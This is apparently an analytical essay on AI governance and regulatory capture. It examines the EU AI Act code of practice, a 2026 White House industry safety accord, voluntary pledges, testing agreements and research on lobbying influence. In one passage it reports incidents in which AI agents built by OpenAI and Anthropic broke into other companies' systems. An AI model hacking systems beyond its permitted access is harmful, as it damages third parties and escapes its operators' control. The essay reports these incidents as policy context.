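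The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to create an AI safety standards body on their own, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027.

The White House was considering something similar in the summer of 2026. According to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026), two options were left by September. One was modeled on FINRA, the body that supervises American stockbrokers, and the companies it oversaw would fund it. The other resembled the film industry's voluntary age ratings. Industry would run both, but they could differ greatly in strictness. Brokers have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is itself supervised by a government agency, while film studios can release films without a rating.

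### The EU code of practice

The AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and further duties when a model poses a "systemic risk". Until harmonised standards exist for these duties, a company can show that it complies by following a code of practice. The Act itself gives model providers and national authorities privileged access to the drafting of this code. Under Article 56, the EU's AI Office may invite them to "participate" in drawing it up, while civil society, academics and other companies may "support the process".

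The European Commission's AI Office nevertheless opened much of the work to others. It invited applications in the summer of 2024, and nearly 1,000 people took part in the first plenary on 30 September. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, the identification of systemic risks, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

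| Stage | Model providers | Civil society, academics and other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary and working groups | Could attend | Could attend if the AI Office accepted their application |
| Written comments on each draft | Could submit | Could submit |
| Workshops for providers with the chairs | Could attend | Could not attend; the chairs planned a workshop for civil society after the third draft |
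| Writing the text | No; the chairs did this | No; the chairs did this |
| Approving the finished code | No; the Commission and member states did this | No; the Commission and member states did this |

The workshops for providers caused the most controversy. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could talk to the chairs directly, while most other participants sat in large online meetings where they could do little more than submit questions and vote for one another's. A two-hour meeting shared equally among 1,000 people would give each about seven seconds, while one shared among 15 companies would give each eight minutes, enough time to explain why a test won't work and answer a follow-up question.

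The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to the providers, who would have to carry out its measures. That is a sound reason to consult the companies closely, but a weaker reason to consult them separately. At a joint workshop, a researcher who tests models could have told the chairs immediately if a company exaggerated the difficulty of a measure. The AI Office promised to give the other participants minutes of the discussions, but someone who reads them later has to object in writing, and by then the chairs may no longer be considering the point.

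The drafts changed in ways that worried civil society. The first, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third, from March 2025, required companies to assess only four kinds of risk in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Risks to fundamental rights were on a second list for companies to consider. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest that month, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act warned the Commission against making it voluntary to assess such risks. The final version, published on 10 July 2025, kept the four compulsory risks but also required companies to follow a process for identifying others, including risks to fundamental rights.

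It is unclear how much the workshops contributed to the shorter list. The chairs presented the first draft as an incomplete outline and said they revised it in response to feedback from all the groups. They may also have had substantive reasons for the change. A company can test before release whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but whether the same model discriminates depends largely on how an employer or a bank later uses it. Still, the shorter list made the code easier to follow for companies, the group that had the extra meetings.

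The companies didn't get everything they wanted, either. By August 2025 about two dozen companies and organizations had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Its refusal suggests that the chairs and the Commission did not simply serve the large labs. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements and demonstrate its compliance in another way.

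### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, involved far fewer people and took much less time. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

The idea came from a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). They were sitting next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. The chief executives agreed on it over a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, about a week after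 the dinner, and President Trump signed it the same day.

The resulting agreement was one page long. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that companies agreed to adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also agreed to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. Independent auditors are to assess the models, and a committee of each company's board is to review progress.

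Six companies signed the Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Stan reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch but that neither company signed. A company that disliked the text could decline to sign without any consequence under the Accord. A job applicant or a hospital that depends on the companies' models can't opt out of the risks in the same way.

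#### Who sets the minimum standards

The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the six companies and agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. By the same day the companies are to announce a process for introducing internal controls. They committed to having "minimum internal standards" for these controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

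Faisal reports that the companies themselves are expected to set these minimum standards. One company might therefore check before every release whether a model tries to break into other computers, while another might check once a year, and both would keep their promise. The auditor wouldn't necessarily correct this, because under the Accord an auditor could find that a company had followed its own standard without asking whether the standard was any good. Companies listed on the stock exchange also choose and pay their own auditors, but other people write the accounting rules, and a regulator can punish an auditor who ignores them.

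Other terms are also vague. Faisal notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are to cover, and that the companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for completing an audit. The dates are still useful, since there were no deadlines in September. In January, journalists and rival companies will be able to ask each signatory who its auditor is and what its standards require, and a company that can't answer will have missed a public deadline.

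The government can do little if that happens. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has senior members. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and the head of the White House science office attended the December meeting (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). But the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). There are no penalties for breaking the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". He also told reporters that the models are so complex that it is "very hard" for outsiders to examine them.

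Outsiders find the models hard to examine partly because the companies control access to them. As that last remark shows, this difficulty can then become an argument for letting only the companies check the models. A government could instead require companies to admit inspectors, and could train people for the job.

#### Whether the Accord is a case of capture

Other decisions in 2026 went the way industry preferred. In June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to new models. The order allowed 30 days for this voluntary review, down from up to 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). In August Zuckerberg called Trump to raise concerns about a proposed national AI regulator. Constantin sees a pattern in which plans for binding review become voluntary after contact with industry.

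OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who attended the September lunch, gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political group aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The public seems to want more than the Accord provides. In a poll taken less than two weeks before the lunch, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

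This evidence is consistent with capture but doesn't prove it. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and an administration that dislikes regulation might well have chosen voluntary commitments even if no executive had called or given money. Congress was also deadlocked, so the practical alternative to the Accord may have been nothing. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the Accord as a step toward self-regulation but says it leaves questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center responded to this general approach by saying that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Even if the administration acted on its own beliefs, Londono and Pascal would still disagree about whether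 those beliefs serve the public.

The signatories don't form a single bloc. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been the most vocal advocate of slowing the development of advanced models, although Huang said that developers were "moving together as one". After the lunch, Amodei said that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. The Accord contains nothing about the pace of development. Companies with privileged access can also have unequal influence. If one of the six had more than the others, it was probably Meta, whose chief executive wrote the draft.

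### Royal invitations and testing agreements

King Charles III invited guests to discuss AI at Dumfries House in Scotland in the autumn of 2026. About two months of negotiations led to the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to a "human-centred approach" to AI, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organizes conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the principles.

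A non-profit wrote these principles, unlike the Accord, which a chief executive wrote. The Foundation's role shows that outsiders can do more than comment when companies make pledges. But the process was invitation-only, so even a digital rights group with a larger budget than the Foundation's would have had no right to join.

Four of the five companies named above had signed the White House Accord a little over two months earlier. They have now made both sets of promises, in addition to those from Seoul and New Delhi and, in most cases, the EU code. Anyone trying to hold them to all of these has to compare several texts with different wording and deadlines. A company that falls short of one set of promises can point to another it has kept, as Drezner expected of states with overlapping treaties.

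Testing agreements let the government examine a model that nobody else outside the company can use, and they give the company regular contact with officials whose findings may affect later rules. Under May 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, the American safety institute evaluates the capabilities and security of early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

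The agreements exclude outsiders as completely as the September lunch did, but they may make capture less likely. Officials who have tested a model don't have to rely on what the company tells them about it, and they can tell real dangers from marketing. Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes an argument for this kind of independent capacity, on the grounds that the labs have good reasons to warn about their models but also an economic incentive to advertise how powerful the models are.

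This works only if the officials have a say in what happens next. The American institute had no role in the June order on early access to models, Axios reported. In August the White House talked with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and others about a framework for reviewing models before release, but had no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Outside researchers therefore couldn't check whether the review would cover the right questions. The institute's experience may also have had little influence.

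### Whether more staff would get outsiders in

Premise P4, that capacity decides who is present where decisions are made, fits these forums even less well than it fits the New Delhi summit. Consumer groups were absent from the Frontier Model Forum because they don't build models, and nobody could apply for a seat at the September lunch. In the EU process, even an organization with a hundred lawyers and engineers could not have joined the providers' workshops without a model of its own.

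The earlier example illustrates the difference. It had five labs, ten civil society groups and 40 forums, and each group had enough staff time for only five forums. Suppose a donor now gives every group as much staff time as a lab, but ten of the forums admit only labs. The labs' share of the seats falls from 75% to 33% in the 30 open forums but stays at 100% in the ten closed ones. If the most important commitments come from those ten, the donor's money will have had little effect.

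Money matters indirectly, since building a leading model takes billions of dollars, whereas P2 and P3 are about staff time, travel and technical knowledge. Small AI companies are in much the same position as civil society. A start-up that builds a medical app on someone else's model may know a lot about how that model fails, but governments do not invite it.

The number of forums isn't the main cause of this exclusion either. A single world body for AI could hold separate workshops for the companies it regulated, and the EU code shows that this can happen within one process under one law. The number of forums and the exclusion are still connected, because a company that can start a forum, or get a president to host one, can choose its members and write the first draft. Civil society groups can start forums too, but the labs have little reason to attend unless a government makes them.

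### The case for talking to a few companies

Officials have good reasons to meet the large labs alone. Only the labs can change how their models behave, so a promise from six of them may do more in a month than a declaration that 90 governments sign. The labs also know things that nobody else does. The Accord's promise to stop models from hacking followed incidents in which agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems, and those two developers had the best records of what their agents did.

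Small meetings are also faster. The Accord took about a week from first conversation to signature. The EU code took more than nine months from its first plenary, and the first AI Act standard took nearly three and a half years from the Commission's request. When the danger is an agent that can already break into computers, a three-year delay could be worse than a flawed text.

Secrecy is sometimes necessary too. At the December meeting, officials and companies also discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that affect cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data and payments secure. They repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Discussing the details in public could have helped attackers before anyone had time to replace the weak cryptographic methods.

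These arguments are stronger for emergencies than for lasting rules. The Accord was quick partly because it left the difficult questions for later, such as what the controls must cover and how strict they must be. The EU code answers many more of these questions, which is one reason it took longer. The companies also don't hold all the relevant knowledge. According to Duball, a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, set off the latest push for safety commitments. Hugging Face knows what such an attack is like for the target, but it isn't one of the six signatories.

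Officials could also divide the subjects differently between private and public discussion. The details of a weakness in cryptography have to stay among a few people until someone has fixed it, but officials could openly discuss what "critical areas" means and how often a company should test its models. Publishing a draft of the minimum standards for a month before January's deadline would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker, and it would have let people who don't own a model point out what was missing.

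## Whether attendance becomes influence, and whether one central forum would do better

An organization has influence over a decision if the decision would have been different had the organization wanted something else. Dür (2008) uses much the same definition in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*. Influence is concentrated when most decisions depend on the wishes of a few organizations. For example, if the rules on testing changed whenever five labs changed their minds but not when fifty other groups did, the labs would have most of the influence, regardless of their share of the seats.

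Attendance records can overstate or understate a participant's influence. Suppose a committee is deciding how long companies must test a new AI model before releasing it. Lab A attends all twelve meetings and argues for a two-week testing period. The committee chooses eight weeks, as in its first draft, and would have done so whatever Lab A wanted. Lab B attends no meetings but gets the exemption it wants for small models, because the ministry in charge runs its tax helpline on a small model from Lab B and officials are afraid of losing it.

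The definition is harder to apply if the officials had concluded on their own that small models were harmless, because Lab B would then have got everything it wanted by luck. The rule and the attendance list would look the same either way, so neither can show whether Lab B had influence. Lab A may also have had influence, even though the draft didn't change. This would be true if a consumer group was pressing for sixteen weeks and Lab A's objections kept the figure at eight.

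Counting delegates therefore can't test P5, the premise that presence brings influence. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* warns that the corporate majority on JTC 21 could enable regulatory capture. The worry is reasonable, but the companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 accepted unchanged failed despite their strong position. Counts also depend on how organizers ask for input. *Lost in Translation* (2025) finds that the mix of respondents to AI consultations in three countries varied with each government's outreach and consultation design. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses and firms 24%.

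### Three ways to study influence

Researchers can measure influence by tracing how a text changed, asking insiders which participants had influence, or comparing what each side wanted with what it got. Dür reviews all three methods and finds problems with each.

Tracing a text means using documents and interviews to reconstruct every step from a group's request to the final decision. Researchers can then consider other explanations for the result, but the evidence usually has gaps, especially where lobbying took place in private. Researchers also have no common standard for judging influence. One study concluded that an oil companies' forum wasn't particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions, even though it had kept the EU from creating a compensation fund for oil pollution and got decisions moved to the international level. Dür objects that a group that achieves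 its aims should count as highly influential. The same disagreement could arise over AI standards, where the answer to a technical question, such as how to measure bias, may determine which products are legal.

Asking insiders is quicker, and it can cover influence that leaves no written record. But it measures a group's reputation for influence. In EU trade policy, non-governmental organizations complain that business has far more influence than they do, while business lobbyists complain about the organizations' power. A group may also exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that opponents don't organize against it.

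Comparing what each group wanted with what was decided works for hundreds of decisions at once, but it can't easily separate influence from luck. The result also depends on the starting point. Suppose current law requires no testing, a draft rule requires eight weeks and the final rule requires six. A lab wanted two weeks and a consumer group wanted ten. The lab seems to have had influence if the draft is the starting point, but the consumer group does if current law is.

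| What the researcher compares | Lab (wanted 2 weeks) | Consumer group (wanted 10 weeks) | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final rule with each side's wish | 4 weeks away | 4 weeks away | Neither |
| The final rule with the draft | 2 weeks closer to its wish | 2 weeks further away | Lab |
| The final rule with having no rule | 2 weeks further away | 6 weeks closer to its wish | Consumer group |

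*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that assessments of lobbying success differ depending on whether researchers consider what would have happened without a decision.

### Who gets texts changed

The largest test of whether connections help uses comments sent to the European Commission. Since 2015 the Commission has published drafts of many of its regulations and given everyone four weeks to comment online, in any official EU language, which makes this one of the easiest forums to enter. *Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart, 2024) examines 129,153 comments on 482 of these drafts and checks which requests appeared in the final texts. Citizens wrote 93% of the comments. Companies and business associations wrote 5,415, and non-governmental organizations wrote 1,141.

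Logeart then matched the comments with records of meetings between organizations and the Commission's members or department heads. Among similar comments on the same regulation, those from organizations that had held such meetings were 25% more likely to succeed. For example, if one in 20 comments from the other organizations succeeded, one in 16 from these organizations would. The effect came mainly from meetings at the top of the Commission. To look for the reason, Logeart used the change of personnel when a new Commission took office, and found suggestive evidence that political connections mattered more than the information or experience an organization had to offer.

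Some of these organizations did better because of their standing with senior officials. Taking part in the consultation can't explain the difference, since all of them did. The organizations that both commented and had meetings averaged 20 meetings each, compared with six for everyone who met the Commission, so online commenting was not mainly a substitute for meetings. The consumer organization BEUC, like Google, had more than 250 meetings, which shows that a well-established public interest group can get the same kind of attention. *Prioritizing professionals* reports that groups with high organizational capacity have more meetings with Commission officials, but that involving their members more doesn't lead to more meetings.

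Together, these findings support the claims that capacity leads to presence and presence leads to influence (P4 and P5), at least where presence means a private meeting. But this happened within a single institution, so it doesn't require many forums.

Other research on the EU seems to contradict this picture. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) examined 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010 and the positions of 1,043 organizations and companies on 112 disputed issues. It found that business was less successful than citizen groups. A later book by the same researchers, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, concludes that business is no more influential there than other interests.

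The findings conflict largely because the studies used different baselines. Logeart asked whether a comment moved the final text away from the draft, while Dür and his two co-authors asked whether the final law left a group better off than it would have been without the law. The Commission often proposes to regulate markets, citizen groups often agree, and companies mostly prefer things as they are. A company can therefore win several changes to a draft and still end up with more obligations than it had before.

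Their study also shows that business can better protect its interests when few groups are fighting over an issue or when the European Parliament has a restricted role. Many AI standards fit both conditions, since the drafting is obscure and parliaments don't take part. But the study starts when the Commission makes a proposal, so it misses any subject that companies kept off the agenda.

Federal agencies in the United States must consider the comments they receive on proposed rules, but commenters are heard much more often than they influence the result. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, but later ones with more data found that it did. A study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 found that the binding text didn't change in about two-thirds of the cases where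 an agency cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, perhaps to protect themselves in court.

*DOCKET* (2026) measures how often commenters' own words enter American rules. It used an AI model to classify 1,000 cases in which a comment matched a provision of a proposed rule and of the final rule.

| What the final rule did with the comment | Share of cases |
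|---|---|
| Adopted wording from the comment | 13.8% |
| Addressed the concern in the agency's own words | 15.8% |
| Covered the same topic, with no sign of influence | 35.0% |
| Rejected the suggestion | 35.4% |

A human check confirmed 80% of the cases in the top row, which would lower that row's figure to about 11%. The agencies adopted commenters' wording in 26% of newly added provisions but only 11% of modified ones. This fits the accounts of participants in JTC 21, who described a company gaining most when it offers text before anything has been drafted.

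### What studies of AI policy have found

The most detailed study of how AI companies influence policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), relies on 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society. The interviews took place in early 2024 and were mostly about the United States. Most interviewees didn't think American AI policy was already captured, although many worried about how much influence industry had. They mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

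| How companies influence policy | Interviews that named it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by deciding which risks people discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influencing academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information reaches officials | 9 |

Only one interviewee mentioned companies deliberately slowing the work of standards bodies. If these experts are right, much of the labs' influence comes before a forum meets or outside it. But Wei and colleagues didn't contact anyone at a company that develops general-purpose models, and they showed interviewees a list of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before the Trump administration's AI policies and the White House Accord.

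*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar patterns in 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. It found 249 cases. The most common involved narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and the avoidance or disputing of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. A company can use both tactics without attending any forum. The count shows which tactics reporters noticed, but not whether those tactics changed the Act or a summit declaration.

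Few studies compare what people asked for in an AI consultation with the final text. Lake (2026) did this for the AI Act in a master's thesis, *What Survives Legalisation?*. He sorted responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation into six groups with similar concerns, then measured how closely each group's themes resembled those of the Commission's 2020 White Paper and of the final Act. Every group's themes were closer to the White Paper than to the Act. The drop in resemblance was smallest for the group concerned with technical governance, such as standards and oversight, and larger for the group concerned with rights. It was largest for the groups concerned with industry's needs and with innovation, although companies and business associations made up about 70% of the industry group.

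Lake doesn't claim to have measured influence. He thinks that when officials turn a policy into law, they drop whatever they can't write as an enforceable duty, whoever proposed it. The method also compares themes rather than positions. A strict law about oversight uses much the same words as a lenient one, so a company that asked for fewer duties and got them could still appear to have lost. The consultation also took place before ChatGPT's release, when the rules for general-purpose models weren't yet the main dispute.

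People disagree about who influenced the American AI Action Plan of 2025. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka's *The People Have Spoken* analysed what technology companies, investors, universities and civil society groups requested when the White House asked for comments early that year. The leaders of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said Big Tech interests had written the plan. Public Knowledge's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* calls it a handout to powerful companies, but says that some experts' comments clearly reached the White House, for example on evaluating AI systems. According to IAPP's *AI in every home*, the plan went further than the commenters had suggested in speeding up permits for data centers. Either the companies had asked for more in private, or the government had its own reasons for going further.

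Better records would help settle such questions. A working group on AI policy in California received more than 60 responses to its draft, and academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report explains how the group used this feedback but, as promised on the feedback form, doesn't attribute comments to anyone. Outsiders therefore can't fully check whether influence was as balanced as participation.

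### Whether one forum would be fairer

The argument about decentralization also holds only if the labs would have less influence with fewer forums. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call governance centralized when a single authoritative institution is at its center, as the WTO is in trade, and decentralized when parallel institutions partly overlap, as in environmental policy. They describe AI governance as strongly decentralized.

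A central body would give small organizations a single forum to follow. Its secretariat could also translate drafts, warn members about deadlines and pay for travel. Because the secretariat would be permanent, groups wouldn't lose their contacts whenever a new country hosted the meeting. If each state had one vote, the 118 countries that had joined none of seven leading AI initiatives by 2024 would have 61% of the votes.

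These advantages depend on the body's rules. In the earlier worked example, having few forums kept the labs' share of the seats low only if each organization could send just one person. Votes by states may not help consumer groups or trade unions, because governments can shut them out. States have the final say at the ITU, for instance, and civil society took no part there in 2002.

A central body would also give interest groups a single place to lobby. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this argument against a central government regulator for AI. It warns that AI companies could capture the regulator, and that many other groups whose interests AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry, would try to influence it. Pressure from so many groups may be a good reason to expect bad rules, but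 it is a weaker reason to expect the labs to write them, since the other groups would often oppose the labs.

#### When a second forum helps

If there is only one forum, a participant who loses there cannot take the issue to another. Whether that protects weaker or stronger participants depends on how multiple forums would otherwise relate to one another.

Suppose a lab has a 30% chance of getting a lenient text through any one forum. If the lab can choose among codes from five forums, it needs to succeed only once, and its chance is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Voluntary codes work roughly like this. But if a text must pass through two forums in turn, the lab has to succeed in both, and its chance is 9% (0.3 × 0.3). The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 was closer to this second case, because JTC 21 and the Commission both examined a text that SC 42 had already approved.

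The calculation assumes that each forum decides independently. If the same engineers sit on both committees, the second is less of a check. A strict text is also harder to adopt when it has to pass through several forums. Where no law exists, the lab can go on as before if nothing passes, so it may be happy with a long series of committees. A second forum protects the public best when companies can't sell a product until somebody has approved the rules, or when a law already applies and the forum only works out the details.

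#### Two central bodies in practice

The EU and the WTO offer a partial test. In the EU, one institution, the Commission, proposes most laws, and research by Dür and his co-authors suggests that business often loses to citizen groups there. This is evidence that centralized law-making need not favor companies. But Logeart found that well-connected organizations in the EU do better when the Commission adopts regulations without a vote in Parliament. Since the Commission is at the center of both processes, centralization can't explain the difference. Parliament might, since Dür and his co-authors also found that business does better when Parliament's powers are limited, but the two studies measured success differently, so they don't prove it.

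A world body for AI would have no elected parliament, so it would probably look more like the WTO, where governments negotiate with one another. The WTO's history with drug patents offers evidence both for and against a central forum. Its patent agreement bound all members at once, so the countries that wanted strong protection for medicines didn't have to persuade each government separately. Poorer countries later won a concession at Doha but lost much of it once the great powers negotiated elsewhere, so a central body can protect weaker countries only while powerful ones can't easily leave it.

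Neither example involves a few companies that control the technology under discussion, so both are imperfect guides to AI governance. They still suggest that how a forum makes decisions matters more than how many forums there are.

The number of forums may still matter because it affects publicity. If business does better when few groups contest an issue, as Dür and his co-authors found, then spreading the same decisions over forty forums could help companies because reporters and campaigners can't follow them all. A dispute that would make headlines at one world body might go unnoticed in a working group. This could help the labs even if they attend no more meetings than anyone else. It is only an inference, because none of these studies compares the same companies' success before and after forums multiplied.

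### Other explanations for the labs' influence

The labs may owe their influence mainly to things that have little to do with forums. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Source of influence | Where the labs should be most successful | Would fewer forums reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too many forums for others to follow | In obscure forums that few outsiders attend | Yes |
| Control of models, information and computing power | On questions that only the labs can answer | Not by itself |
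| Governments' dependence on the labs | With governments that need their services or investment | No |
| Political spending | With politicians who face elections | No |

Control of information is a common explanation for industry influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, industry knows more than regulators and a few companies hold most of the resources, all of which apply to AI. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts, who often work for the companies. Academics who need a company's data or computers for their research may also find it harder to give independent advice.

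Public comments support this explanation less than one might expect. Tran and colleagues analysed the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 American requests for input on AI. Business was the largest group, with 709 comments, but comments from universities and civil society groups contained well over twice as many citations as business comments of the same length, so companies didn't overwhelm officials with research. However, their trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, so companies and associations may divide the work.

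But citations are a poor measure of what a company knows. An engineer who describes how her company's unreleased model behaves has no paper to cite, and a company can gain more by withholding a result than by submitting one. Companies can also share information in private meetings, which produce no public comments to analyse. The low number of citations is therefore evidence against the idea that companies gain influence by flooding the public record, but they may still gain it from their control of the models.

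A government's dependence on companies can affect its policy even when they don't lobby. Dür calls this structural power, where officials adjust a policy because companies might otherwise invest elsewhere. He gives a similar example from farming, where the Commission is likely to anticipate the farm lobby's reaction before it proposes a reform. Governments that rely on the labs for public services, as Estonia does for AI in schools, have another reason to be careful, although nobody has shown that this changed Estonia's position on any rule.

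AI companies and their executives also spend money on politics outside the forums. In February 2026, Leading the Future, a political group that got much of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported having $125 million, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Its affiliates opposed Alex Bores, a candidate who had co-sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. Groups funded by Meta and Anthropic planned to spend $65 million and $20 million respectively. A politician who sees a colleague attacked like this may drop a bill before any committee discusses it. But the companies don't all back the same candidates, so their spending partly cancels out.

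These explanations can also reinforce the one about forums. Every new forum that wants to know what an unreleased model can do has to ask the same few companies, and each request gives those companies another chance to choose what to disclose. Merging the forums would reduce the number of requests, but only the companies would still have the answers. Inspectors with a legal right to examine the models could provide some of those answers, and any number of forums could use their findings.

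## Ways to widen participation and what is known about them

An organization participates effectively in a forum when it has enough capacity and standing to change the text. Standing means a recognized place in the process while the wording can still change. Effective participation does not guarantee influence, because a well-prepared group with standing can still lose the argument. Inclusion is not enough for effective participation, because a group may be allowed to take part at every stage but have nobody to send.

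A group with funding but no vote is hard to classify, because it can participate effectively only if it has a right to be present while people write the text. Suppose the EU pays for a trade union expert to join a working group of JTC 21. She can't vote when the national standards bodies approve the finished standard, but the working group drafts by consensus, so she can propose or object to sentences until the drafting ends. If an international committee then refuses to admit her, the funding achieves nothing there.

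A delegate who speaks for several groups has a harder job when they disagree. Suppose a consumer group and a privacy group share a delegate. The consumer group wants companies to keep records of chatbot conversations for two years so that investigators can trace harm, while the privacy group wants the records deleted after 30 days. Both groups participate effectively through her on a clause about testing, where they agree. On the clause about records, she can argue for one group and abandon the other, or stay silent and help neither. She can also present both positions, but the committee may pick the one it prefers.

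The table applies these two cases to the main remedies.

| Remedy | Barrier it lowers | Funded group with no vote | Delegate for groups that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel grants and fellowships | Fares and hotels | Can attend, but its status stays the same | Each group can send its own delegate if the money is enough |
| Remote attendance | Fares, hotels, visas | Can attend more often, with the same status | The groups can join online for the disputed clause |
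| Joint delegations | Staff time | Reaches more forums, still without a vote | Creates the problem |
| Public funding of experts | Staff time, expertise | Argues better before the vote | Can pay for a second expert |
| Limits on company seats | Being outnumbered | Helps while a chair judges consensus, but not in a vote by countries | Little effect |
| Disclosure of employers and clients | Hidden interests | Can show that several speakers share an employer | Others learn whom she speaks for |
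| Open minutes and drafts | Lack of information | Can show publicly that a committee ignored its objection | Her groups can check what she said |
| Shared calendar or secretariat | Time spent monitoring forums | Hears of meetings earlier | Has more time to settle a position |
| Merging or linking forums | Costs that recur in each forum | Depends on the merged forum's rules | With fewer meetings, each group may manage its own delegate |

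### Travel grants and fellowships

ICANN, which coordinates domain names, has one of the best-documented programs. Since 2007 its fellowships have brought people, mostly newcomers from poorer regions, to its meetings. The fellowships cost an average of $3,348 per person per meeting, according to Domain Incite, a news site about the domain name industry. At that price, 60 fellows at each of three yearly meetings cost about $600,000, less than half a percent of the $138 million that ICANN planned to spend in its 2019 financial year.

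ICANN (2017) surveyed 597 former fellows and received 317 replies. Of those who replied, 62% were still involved in its community. Far fewer worked on policy, with 61 people (19%) rating themselves as active contributors or higher in working groups and 35 doing so for public comments. The shares among all former fellows are probably lower, since people who had lost interest were less likely to reply.

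Of the 118 respondents who weren't involved, 61% said they lacked the money to attend meetings or other activities. ICANN had already paid for them at least once, but a single grant doesn't cover later meetings. Another 31% didn't know how to get involved, a problem a mentor could solve for less than the cost of another flight.

A year later, ICANN asked its community groups what they thought of the program. According to ICANN's *Draft Summary of Findings from the Community Consultation* (2018), about half of the groups that replied called it effective but open to improvement, and about half couldn't tell because nobody had measured the results. The groups credited it with bringing in people from underserved regions but thought it did less for policy work.

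Ferdeline (2018), who sat on the council that manages policy for generic domain names, was much harsher. He described people who traveled repeatedly at ICANN's expense, as fellows, then coaches, then senior coaches. One skipped meetings to go sightseeing and had never drafted a comment or joined a working group. He proposed supporting a few people for three to six meetings each. Their own groups would choose them and agree on a plan, and those who made too little progress would lose their place. His main evidence was his own experience. A different program had guaranteed his travel for a year, so he signed up for working groups knowing he could finish the work.

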